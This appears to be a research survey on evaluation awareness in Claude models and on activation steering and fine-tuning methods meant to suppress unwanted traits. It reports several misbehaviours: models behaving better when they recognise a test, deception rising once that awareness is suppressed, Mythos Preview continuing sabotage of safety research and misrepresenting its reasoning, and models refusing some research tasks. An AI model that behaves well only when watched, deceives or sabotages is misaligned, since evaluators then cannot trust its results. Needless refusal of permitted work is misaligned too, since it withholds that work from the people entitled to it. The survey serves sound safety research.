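In Claude Opus 4.7, also released in April 2026, suppressing evaluation awareness increased deception more than it did in earlier models. Mythos Preview singled out this result when it reviewed the model's system card, which *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* (2026) summarises. How serious this is depends on what the graders counted as deception. In Opus 4.5, for example, the typical failure was to keep quiet about a developer's instructions, which is less serious than giving a user harmful advice.

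### Two explanations for the increase in misuse

Anthropic offers two explanations for the results on Opus 4.6. The model may behave better when it detects a test, in which case it would help with misuse more often in ordinary use than the tests suggest. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse. It would then run the same check on real malicious requests, and suppressing the check would make the model look more willing to help with misuse than it is.

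The second explanation can work in two ways. One is that the vector may overlap with a separate direction that the model uses to recognise harmful requests. If the cosine between them is 0.3, subtracting a vector of length 10 also reduces the activation's component along the harm direction by 3. This could make a dangerous request look safer to the model, whether or not the model represented the request as a test. A more carefully chosen vector would avoid this.

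Alternatively, the vector may be accurate, and suspecting a test may itself help the model refuse, in which case a better vector would not help. In one scenario, Mythos Preview acted as a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace, where a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and its written reasoning was about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer described its activations as "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". This description combines the test and the manipulation, and the same request from a real buyer might well lead to a similar description.

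The training of Opus 4.5 supports this explanation. Anthropic trained the model to reason more carefully about the motives behind users' prompts, and suspects this encouraged it to consider that the user might be testing it when a prompt seemed designed to provoke a bad response. If so, the model learned to recognise tests and manipulation partly from the same training.

The pattern of results in Opus 4.6 also fits. Suppression most increased cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, where the model has to judge someone else's intentions. Rates of blackmail, sycophancy and sabotage stayed near zero, although suppression should make many kinds of behaviour worse if recognising a test improves behaviour in general. These near-zero rates are weaker evidence than they look, because much unstated awareness remained after suppression in the blackmail scenario.

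Other results favour the first explanation. Suppressing the monitoring vector in Mythos Preview increased misbehaviour, even though the vector came from prompts about whether anyone reviews the model's outputs, which have no obvious connection with recognising misuse. The larger rise in deception in Opus 4.7 is also hard to attribute to a failure to recognise malicious users, since a model can deceive a user whose request is innocent.

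Anthropic saw no obvious difference in behaviour between the scenarios in which Mythos Preview most often showed unstated awareness and the others, which is weak evidence against the first explanation. If awareness improved behaviour, we might expect better scores in the scenarios with more awareness. But those scenarios may also offer stronger temptations, which would hide such an improvement.

An experiment on real misuse attempts could distinguish between the two explanations. If awareness matters only because the model behaves better when tested, suppressing it should change little in conversations the model already treats as real. If the vector carries part of the model's ability to recognise misuse, suppression should also make the model help real malicious users more often. Researchers could run this experiment safely by replaying recorded requests without sending anyone the answers.

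Steering would complicate even that experiment, because a conversation with no sign of a test would end up with a negative amount of the component. The model might then be more certain that the situation is real than it would be in any ordinary conversation, and become unusually trusting. Mean replacement would avoid this if the researchers used the average over real conversations, since a typical real conversation would then barely change.

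Until someone can tell the explanations apart, it is safer to assume the higher rate of misbehaviour. Even at that rate, Opus 4.6 behaves better in the audits than the unsteered Sonnet 4.5. The higher rate is not a true worst case, because a model with no remaining evaluation awareness might misbehave more than the steered one did.

### Making the tests more realistic

Testers can also change the test instead of the model. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did this when it tested early access versions of Claude models for willingness to sabotage safety research. It distinguishes evaluation awareness caused by the environment, meaning the model's tools and surroundings, from awareness caused by the task itself.

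The institute improved its testing software, then asked models to distinguish records of real use from ordinary tasks run in that software. They could not do so reliably, which suggests that the software no longer revealed that they were being tested. But when asked, the models could still reliably distinguish safety tests from harmless real use. Opus 4.5 was slightly better at this than Sonnet 4.5, even though it mentioned the possibility of a test slightly less often without being asked.

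Awareness caused by the task is harder to remove because a safety test has to contain an opportunity to misbehave. A model that rarely encounters such opportunities in ordinary work can treat one as a sign that it is being tested. Steering doesn't depend on disguising the scenario, so it could complement a realistic test environment. The environment would remove the obvious cues, leaving less awareness to suppress, so weaker steering that does less damage might be enough.

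UK AISI found that none of the models sabotaged research in these tests, though Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with certain research tasks. The researchers did not alter the models, so the second explanation for the steering results doesn't apply to this finding. However, the models could have recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests without saying so. A model that can identify a test when asked has the cues available, but may not use them unasked.

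In later tests, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6 and was much more likely to produce outputs that misrepresented its written reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to share these behaviours. In Anthropic's audits, by contrast, Mythos Preview behaved better than Opus 4.6 even with its evaluation awareness suppressed. Both results can be correct because the tests cover different behaviours, but how two models rank can depend more on the choice of scenarios than on whether evaluation awareness is suppressed. UK AISI warns that the models may have recognised its tests and that it covered only a limited number of scenarios.

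Some tests may be too recognisable to fix. The blackmail, research-sabotage and framing scenarios produced so much evaluation awareness that Anthropic stopped using them as its main evidence of how its models behave when working autonomously. The Opus 4.5 report includes them only as a case study.

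## Measuring and limiting what steering damages

Anthropic chose how strongly to steer against evaluation awareness by checking for strange outputs. Such checks can miss damage, because a steered model may write fluently and still make more arithmetic mistakes. Several studies from 2026 measure the damage with separate tests, and two of them try to predict or reduce it. All the studies used open models with at most 14 billion parameters.

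### Contrastive activation addition

Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024, is a difference of means built from matched pairs. Suppose the behaviour is sycophancy. Each example is a question in which the user states an opinion, with one answer that agrees and one that doesn't. The researcher runs the model on the question followed by the agreeing answer and records the activation at the answer, then repeats this with the other answer. The steering vector is the average difference over N questions:

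v = (1/N) · sum of (activation with agreeing answer − activation with other answer)

Both runs contain the same question, so its topic and wording largely cancel.

The method adds α·v to the residual stream at one layer as the model generates each token of its reply. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it.

The best layer to steer depends on the model. *How Far Can You Steer?* tested four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The most effective layers were between 35% and 52% of the way through the network in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and between 63% and 70% in Qwen2.5.

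Values of α are hard to compare across layers and models because activations differ in length. A better measure is relative strength, which is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer. Anthropic used a similar scale for Opus 4.6.

### Choosing a strength, then freezing it

A behaviour–capability frontier shows the largest change in behaviour that steering can produce for each permitted loss of ability. *How Far Can You Steer?* measures this frontier for seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, acceptance of correction or shutdown, survival instinct, preference for short-term reward, and coordination with other AI systems. The tests are two-choice questions, and the score is the average probability the model gives to the answer showing the behaviour.

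The procedure first picks a layer for each behaviour, based only on how far steering there moves the behaviour. It then tries nine values of α from −2 to 2 and measures accuracy on three protected tests: MMLU, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. The permitted loss, or budget, is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. A value of α qualifies only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy change stays within the budget on all three tests. The procedure then uses the qualifying value that moves the behaviour most, or zero if none helps.

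Each budget leads to 56 choices, one for each combination of four models, seven behaviours and two directions (strengthening and weakening). Because the best of several noisy results is often partly lucky, the procedure keeps these choices unchanged and repeats both kinds of test on new questions. A choice passes if the behaviour still clearly moves in the intended direction and all three abilities stay within the budget.

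The average change in behaviour was almost the same on the new questions (0.124) as on the original ones (0.125), but the limits on lost ability held less reliably. With a 1-point limit, only 24 of the 56 choices involved any steering. The change in behaviour held for 23 of these, but only 9 also stayed within the limit. With a 3-point limit, 55 choices involved steering and 40 met both conditions. With a 5-point limit, all 56 involved steering and 43 met both.

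Some interventions probably failed the 1-point budget because the tests were small. MMLU and HellaSwag each had 1,500 new questions. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 4% of them, with as many gains as losses. The true change in accuracy is zero, but the measured change has a standard error of √(0.04/1500), or about 0.5 points, so the confidence interval reaches about 1 point below the measured change. This harmless intervention would fail a 1-point budget about half the time on one test alone. The paper acknowledges that low survival at this budget may not mean real damage.

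Across the three budgets, the procedure chose 109 different interventions. The table compares them with two controls described earlier: random vectors that disrupt the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount, and vectors computed from the same examples with randomly flipped signs. The last two columns show how often the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of 20 such controls.

| Model | Interventions | Average change in probability | Beat disruption-matched controls | Beat flipped-sign controls |
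|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23 | 0.168 | 91% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.088 | 84% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 0.163 | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 0.081 | 83% | 79% |

The average change in behaviour was close to zero for both types of control, so disturbance alone does not explain the results. Individual flipped-sign vectors varied more, and in Llama 3.1 nearly half of the real vectors did not clearly outperform them. The models that changed most were not the ones that best kept their abilities. Under a 3-point limit, 12 of Qwen2.5's 14 choices remained, compared with 8 of Mistral's 14.

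### Losses outside the protected tests

An intervention can pass three tests and still damage something else. With the 3-point choices, accuracy on the mathematics problems of GSM8K fell by 10.2 points on average, far outside the budget, although the sample had only 64 problems and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. In the protected tests, the model chooses among given answers, whereas a GSM8K solution takes many steps. Steering acts on every token, so small errors could accumulate.

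The effect on behaviour also changed when the models wrote free replies. The models answered 24 prompts per behaviour, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rated how strongly each reply showed the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Behaviour | Steered to weaken it | Unsteered | Steered to strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
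| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended, but steering against hallucination slightly increased hallucination. The same hallucination vectors had worked in seven of eight cases on two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A vector built from paired answers may therefore change which answer a model picks without making the text it writes more accurate.

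The table also leaves out some of the worst damage. Llama 3.1 failed to finish its reply within 4,096 tokens on 7 of the 24 prompts when steered against refusal, and on 5 when steered towards hallucination. The analysis excluded those prompts before rating.

Even sycophancy vectors transferred only partly between topics. In one test, vectors built from questions about language research were applied to political questions, and vice versa. Among the nine cases with a clear effect on the original topic, the median vector kept 46.5% of that effect on the other topic.

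### Comparing steering with a written instruction

If an instruction in the prompt achieves the same change with less damage, there is little reason to steer. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The models had to work one of 500 concepts into their answers to ordinary instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rated from 0 to 2 how clearly the concept appeared.

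There were eleven measures of side effects:

- relevance to the user's instruction, and fluency
- accuracy on MMLU, mathematics, language understanding and TruthfulQA
- compliance with precise formatting instructions
- two measures of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones

Yang and colleagues expressed each of the eleven losses as a share of its measure's full range, then averaged them. A result of 0.12 therefore means an average loss of 12% of the range.

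In the main prompting baseline, another language model writes a short instruction to mention the concept, and the researchers place it before the user's request. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B on English requests and 50 concepts, with each method at the strength that gave its best overall score. All three results are on the 0-to-2 scale.

| Method | Source of the intervention | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
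|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Written instruction | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | Learned, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RePS | Learned, one layer | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| HyperSteer | Generated by a trained network | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learned, one layer | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| DiffMean | Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Random | Difference of means with random labels | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

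On both models, every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects on average. Prompting isn't better for every purpose, though, because A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly, with an average side effect of 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.12 on the larger.

The finding does not depend much on how the eleven measures are weighted. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. When all sets were equally likely, over 99.8% of draws had no method that beat prompting on both counts. When the draws put most of the weight on a few measures, this was true of 89% of draws for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

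Methods that learn their intervention generally did better than those that compute it from activations, as Tigges and colleagues had found for sentiment. But a difference of means needs fewer examples to reach most of its full effect.

The comparison probably understates what a difference of means can do. All the single-layer methods acted at layer 20, which is 48% of the way through the 9B model but 77% of the way through the 2B model. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, no model's best layer was more than 70% of the way through. A poor choice of layer would hurt DiffMean without affecting prompting.

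The task also suits prompting, because chat models are trained to follow instructions and "mention this concept" is an easy one. Many behaviours that people want to remove are harder to prompt away. For example, telling a model that it is not being tested could make it more suspicious. The result is a good reason to try prompting first when an instruction can express the goal, but it is weak evidence about subtracting behaviours that the model doesn't control on request.

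Testing only in English can also miss damage. When the requests to the 9B model were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, HyperSteer's loss of relevance rose from 0.44 to 0.82, while prompting's rose from 0.04 to 0.08.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every ability and behaviour after each change takes a lot of work. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) asked whether they could predict the side effects from the unsteered model alone. They first measured side effects for 67 behaviours, ranging from brevity and empathy to detecting harmful intent, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B.

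For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means vector and checked that steering with it changed that behaviour. Between 47 and 52 vectors per model passed. They steered with each of these at five strengths on 96 prompts, and Gemma 4 31B rated every reply for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The slope of a rating against steering strength measures how much steering one behaviour changes another.

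Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, which is about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths. The largest effect in Gemma 3 4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model take more initiative.

A single axis, running from brief to elaborate answers, accounts for about 64% of the variation in these effects in each model. For instance, steering towards thorough explanation also tends to produce more examples and more initiative. Length alone explains at most 19% of the side effects.

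The side effects are often asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

This rules out a common safety check, which compares two steering vectors by their cosine. Cosine is symmetric, so the check predicts the same effect of A on B as of B on A, and it must be wrong about one of them whenever the two effects have opposite signs. Even the best variant of this check explained only 23% of the variation in side effects. A low cosine with the refusal direction was also no evidence that a vector would not affect refusal.

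*How Far Can You Steer?* found much the same with its seven behaviours. The cosine between two vectors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of steering one behaviour on the other, and the size of the cosine was almost unrelated to the size of the effect. Side effects were largest about 42% of the way through the network. In the two Llama models and Mistral, the procedure had placed 15 of its 21 vectors at that depth, so the layers that give the most control may also cause the most side effects.

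Ong and colleagues' predictor treats the steered behaviour and the affected one differently. It has two parts, both fitted to ordinary, unsteered replies. A matrix W predicts the activation four or five layers after the steering point from the activation at that point. A linear probe r for each behaviour predicts its rating from the later activation. The predicted effect of steering with vector v on the behaviour with probe r is

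(Wv)·r

As a toy example, suppose v = (1, 0) and the layers in between add half of the first number to the second, so Wv = (1, 0.5). If r = (−0.2, 1), the dot product of Wv and r is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, which predicts that steering should strengthen the behaviour. The dot product of v and r is −0.2, which has the wrong sign because it leaves out the effect of those layers.

The table shows how well several methods ranked a behaviour's side effects without using measurements of that behaviour's effects. The figures are rank correlations with the measured effects, for behaviours that probes could detect reliably.

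| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Full predictor | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar behaviour already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The predictor was better at predicting the sign of an effect than its size. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. For size, using each behaviour's average past change worked better, because some behaviours are sensitive to almost any steering. Someone with a new vector could use the forecasts to decide what to test first, but the forecasts can't replace the tests because they get at least a fifth of the signs wrong.

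Better probes would probably help more than a better W. When Ong and colleagues replaced Wv with the real change in activations after steering, the correlations barely improved. The ratings are also a weak point. One researcher rated samples for 15 behaviours without seeing the model's ratings, and agreement met the study's own standard for only four of them. The broad pattern was similar in all three models, but the behaviours that affected safety differed between the Gemma and Qwen families, so side effects measured in one small model may not apply to another.

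### Activations the model has never met

Overlap between behaviours does not obviously explain why steering against hallucination should harm arithmetic, but the way models are trained might. Each layer learns to process the activations that earlier layers normally produce, which fill only a small part of the space of possible activations. A small step along a meaningful direction stays close to that part, but a large step can leave it, and later layers have not been trained to respond sensibly there. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for some of the increase in misbehaviour when it steered Opus 4.5.

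If this is right, damage should grow with steering strength and depend little on what the vector means. The first prediction holds in *How Far Can You Steer?*, where relative strength had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the loss in text prediction, and the relationship was positive in all four models. Yang and colleagues likewise found that side effects generally grew with steering strength. This evidence is indirect, because a large change along a direction in which activations vary widely may still leave them within their normal range.

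The second prediction fails for changes in behaviour. When Ong and colleagues steered with a random direction at 7.5 times the normal strength, the ratings moved by only about 0.007 points. Yet a random step should leave the familiar region at least as easily as a meaningful step of the same length, because activations vary little along most directions. The check was small, but typical side effects, at 0.2, are much larger than 0.007.

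The direction of steering also affects a model's ability. In Gemma 2 2B, some weak steering vectors raised accuracy on MMLU, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If steering changed accuracy only by moving activations outside their familiar region, both directions should lower it.

Each account probably explains a different kind of damage. Overlap between directions changes other behaviours even at low strength. Ong and colleagues limited their steering to strengths at which the text stayed coherent, so most of their side effects should come from overlap. Unfamiliar activations better explain the endless replies and general loss of fluency at high strength.

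### COAST: the least disruptive change

If the damage from a given amount of steering depends on how it moves the activation, one can look for the least damaging way to steer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) treat this search as an optimisation problem in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, and call their method COAST.

Let h be the original activation, x the steered one and d the direction of the target behaviour, all scaled to length one. Other features correspond to other directions f. Steering changes the amount of such a feature by f·(x − h), and the collateral damage is the average square of that change over all the features:

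damage = E[(f·(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

Here Σ is the average of ffᵀ. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so COAST instead uses the average of hhᵀ over activations from ordinary text. This penalizes movement along directions in which activations are usually large.

COAST then finds the x with the least damage that satisfies

length of x = 1 and d·x = α

The first condition keeps the activation's length unchanged, because the method restores the original scale afterwards. The second fixes how strongly the result points towards the target. The possible results that meet both conditions form a sphere.

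If Σ treats all directions alike, the solution is to rotate h straight towards d until d·x reaches α, which is an existing method called spherical interpolation, or Slerp. COAST starts from the Slerp solution and takes small steps that reduce the damage while staying on the sphere. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this path leads to the best possible solution if the steps are small enough.

If h = (0, 1, 0), d = (1, 0, 0) and α = 0.6, Slerp gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). If every coordinate has an average square of 1, and the first and third tend to rise together, with an average product of 0.8, the damage from Slerp is 0.40. COAST gives about (0.60, 0.72, −0.35), with a damage of 0.23. It lowers the third coordinate so that features that respond to the first and third together change less.

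The example conflicts with the account based on unfamiliar activations. The first and third coordinates normally rise together, so an activation with one high and the other low is unusual. A standard measure of how unusual a point is (the squared Mahalanobis distance) gives 1.6 for Slerp's answer and 2.8 for COAST's. COAST can therefore reduce its own measure of damage while moving the activation further from those the model normally produces.

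The experiments used four chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Success rate is how often the steered model showed the intended behaviour, and accuracy is the average over six benchmarks of 100 questions each. At the same success rate, COAST kept up to 20 points more accuracy than plain vector addition. Its success rate was up to 30 points higher than that of an earlier method that rotates activations within a fixed plane. But Slerp, which ignores Σ, did nearly as well as COAST. The table averages over all steering strengths.

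| Model | Success, Slerp | Success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

Most of the gain over plain addition thus seems to come from rotating the activation without changing its length, and little from weighting the damage. COAST improved on Slerp most in the smallest model and was slightly less successful than Slerp in the largest, so there is no sign that the weighting matters more in larger models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that COAST falls behind in some cases because its steps are too large. COAST slowed generation by at most 4%.

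They also report that their damage measure predicts lost accuracy, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks in Qwen2.5 14B. But they varied the steering strength, and any measure that grows with strength would correlate with the loss. Comparing their measure with the plain distance between x and h would show whether including Σ improves the prediction.

### Vectors that depend on the input

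Unlike directional ablation, plain addition pushes every token equally, even in the middle of a calculation. PSR, one of the methods in Yang and colleagues' comparison, learns how hard to push:

h′ = h + g(h)·v

Training sets both the direction v and the function g, which computes a strength from the activation at each token. A-PSR does this at every layer and S-PSR at one. HyperSteer varies the vector itself, using a separate network to generate one for each input from a description of the target and the model's activations.

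The single-layer methods allow the fairest test of whether adapting steering strength to the input helps. S-PSR adapts its strength and ReFT-r1 does not. In Gemma 2 9B, they increased the concept score about equally, by 1.22 and 1.24 points, but S-PSR lost 0.33 points of relevance while ReFT-r1 lost 0.91. In Gemma 2 2B, S-PSR lost more relevance than ReFT-r1 (0.59 points versus 0.32) for a larger gain in concept score (0.78 versus 0.68). The two methods also differ in how they are trained, so adaptive strength may not explain the difference in either model.

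A-PSR had the best overall score of the steering methods on both models, but it acts at every layer, which could account for some of its lead. It also depends on having enough data. On the 9B model, with 144 training examples per concept, it improved a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by 1.18, compared with 1.03 for prompting. In a separate test with 24 examples, it improved the score by 0.91, compared with 1.06 for prompting.

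## Removing a component during fine-tuning

Steering a finished model disturbs activations that its later layers have learned to use. Developers can instead intervene during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, and then run the finished model without steering. This could help when the model would otherwise learn an unwanted trait from the training data along with the intended skill.

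The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. The models apparently learned what sort of assistant writes such code, as well as how to write it.

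### Ablation and preventative steering

Two methods from 2025 try to block the trait and keep the skill, and they do opposite things to the activations. Concept ablation fine-tuning, by Casademunt and colleagues, removes directions tied to the unwanted trait. The researchers find candidates with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions along which activations vary most, or among the features of a sparse autoencoder. If the columns of V are the chosen directions, at right angles to one another and of length one, training replaces each activation h with

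h′ = h − VVᵀh

This is directional ablation with several directions at once. The ablation stops when training ends.

The other method comes from *Persona Vectors*, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. A persona vector v is the difference between a model's mean activations on answers that show a trait, such as sycophancy, and on answers that show its opposite. One option is to subtract v from the fine-tuned model's activations whenever the model runs. Preventative steering instead adds v during training, changing the activation h to h′ = h + c·v, and stops adding it afterwards.

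### Why adding a trait can prevent it

It seems odd to prevent a trait by adding it, but a toy example shows how this can work. Suppose the training answers show the trait at level 3 and the model's own level is a, which starts at 0. Training adjusts a to minimise half the squared difference between 3 and the level that later layers receive. If a constant c is added, later layers receive a + c, and gradient descent pushes a by an amount proportional to

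3 − a − c

| During training | Later layers receive | Initial push on a | Level after the intervention ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | a | +3 | 3 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding 3 | a + 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding 5 | a + 5 | −2 | −2 |
| Subtracting 3 | a − 3 | +6 | 6 |

Adding 3 supplies all of the trait needed to fit the data, so training doesn't push the model to learn it. Ablation also removes that push, because changing *a* no longer affects the loss. But ablation leaves the training answers as hard to predict as before, so training still pushes the model to fit them in some other way. Subtracting the trait during training makes the model learn twice as much of it to compensate.

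*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) measured this push in Qwen2.5 7B, on answers written to be "evil", as the cosine between the persona vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activation. The cosine was 0.0122 without steering, so training pushed towards the trait, and −0.0214 with the vector added, so training pushed away from it. Adding a random vector of the same length also created an opposing push, but along the random vector's own direction, where training had barely pushed before.

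Their trained models also resemble the "adding 5" row. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the activations towards "evil", while preventative steering left them further from "evil" than the original model's were. The method could also undo a trait the model had already learned. When a strongly "evil" model continued training on the same data, its score ended 61 points lower on a 100-point scale with the vector added than without it.

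The toy example is incomplete, though. Grant and colleagues also trained a model without steering, deleting the gradient's component along the persona vector at every layer. The model still became "evil", scoring 89.6 compared with 90.0 for ordinary training. When they forced that component to point away from the trait, the score was 0.5. Nadaf likewise prevented certain weights from changing along the trait's directions, and misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction.

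Removing the push along one direction is therefore not enough, possibly because later layers can learn to respond more strongly to whatever amount of the component is already present. Ablating the component from the activations during training prevents this, because those layers never receive it.

Another common explanation for preventative steering, that the vector makes the unwanted answers easier to predict and so leaves less to learn, holds only at low strengths. In Grant and colleagues' experiment, the vector lowered the initial loss at strengths up to 1 and raised it at 2, yet protection kept improving up to 9. Similarly, once c exceeds 6 in the toy example, the initial loss is higher than with no intervention, but the push away from the trait is stronger than at any smaller c.

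### Ablation on insecure code and bad advice

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that concept ablation fine-tuning cut misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and about sixfold in Mistral Small 24B. They tested a simpler version that ablates a single direction, the difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers. Nadaf ablated a small subspace, found before any fine-tuning by having the model read identical answers after descriptions of the speaker as reckless or as cautious. Because the answers were identical, their content could not explain the differences in activation.

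The two studies used different questions and judges, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Training data | Misaligned, no ablation | Misaligned, ablation | Misaligned, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake and Eberstadt, Qwen2.5 32B | Insecure code | 4.75% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Nadaf, Qwen2.5 14B | Bad advice | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |

Drake and Eberstadt's model still learned the task, writing insecure code in 8.0% of cases, compared with 10.4% for the random control. But they trained each version only once, and misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, or from 38 to 13 out of 800, on only eight questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that such rates depend on the few questions used, the judge and the scoring thresholds, and can confuse misalignment with lost ability.

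Nadaf's result is stronger, with three training runs and 2,100 answers, but the model no longer gave bad advice even on the topic it was trained on. Its score for the trained behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0. It is therefore unclear whether the ablation removed misalignment or the ability to represent a bad character at all. A model trained on harmless data with the same ablation learned its task fully. Nadaf does not treat this as independent evidence, because the score for the trained behaviour comes from the same alignment ratings as the misalignment rate.

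Nadaf's random control removed as many dimensions as the real ablation, but probably much less of each activation. The random ablations in the earlier cases had the same weakness. Nadaf did rule out the possibility that the ablation worked by disturbing the model's role as an assistant. The ablated subspace overlapped with a direction associated with that role, but leaving that direction intact gave the same 0.0%.

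The same ablation was much less effective when Nadaf applied it after fine-tuning, removing only 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%). Drake and Eberstadt also ablated a direction after training, in a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, and misalignment fell from 21.4% to 9.8%. After training, much of the trait evidently no longer depends on the directions that were needed to form it.

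The training method also affects how much misalignment results. Drake and Eberstadt's ablation experiment used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights. In their main comparison on insecure code, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. They suggest that a small adapter learns the misaligned persona because this fits the code with little capacity, whereas full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the code directly. This may not hold in other models, since full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o.

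### Adding the vector during training or subtracting it afterwards

In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) compared the two uses of a persona vector. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended, with 20 phrasings of each. Training a model on unfamiliar facts can also train it to make unsupported claims, so they expected more hallucination and tried to prevent it with a hallucination vector.

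| Version | Accuracy on the new facts | Hallucination score (0–100) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% | about 20 | Baseline |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | 93% | Raised | Not the target of steering |
| Vector subtracted afterwards | 37% | about 20 | Substantially lower |
| Vector added during training | 79% | about 20 | Preserved |

Both methods brought hallucination back to its original level, but subtracting the vector after fine-tuning made the model lose more than half of what it had learned. This is probably because a model trained with the vector in place learns the facts while compensating for it, whereas subtracting the vector later disturbs activations that the new facts already depend on. Chen and Arditi did not compare either method with a random vector.

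Grant and colleagues ran that control. On the strongly "evil" data, adding the right vector at one layer lowered the trait score from 91.7 to 33.3. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait, and a sycophancy vector left 95%. The model had therefore not simply learned to be "evil" only when any unusual signal was present.

Another test measured how much the method blocks a harmless habit. The "evil" training answers were rewritten in capital letters, so that a selective method would let the model learn the capitals but not the trait. Without steering, 99.4% of the model's text was in capitals and its "evil" score was 91.9. Adding the vector lowered these figures to 50.8% and 37.5. Stronger steering almost completely blocked both the trait and the capitals.

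### Changes that MMLU does not detect

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether the method affects a model's willingness to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the trait scores to 89–100%. They then repeated the training with the vector for that trait added at one layer. The table shows the results at the highest steering strength. HarmBench measures how often harmful requests succeed.

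| Model | Trait | Trait score with steering | HarmBench success, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

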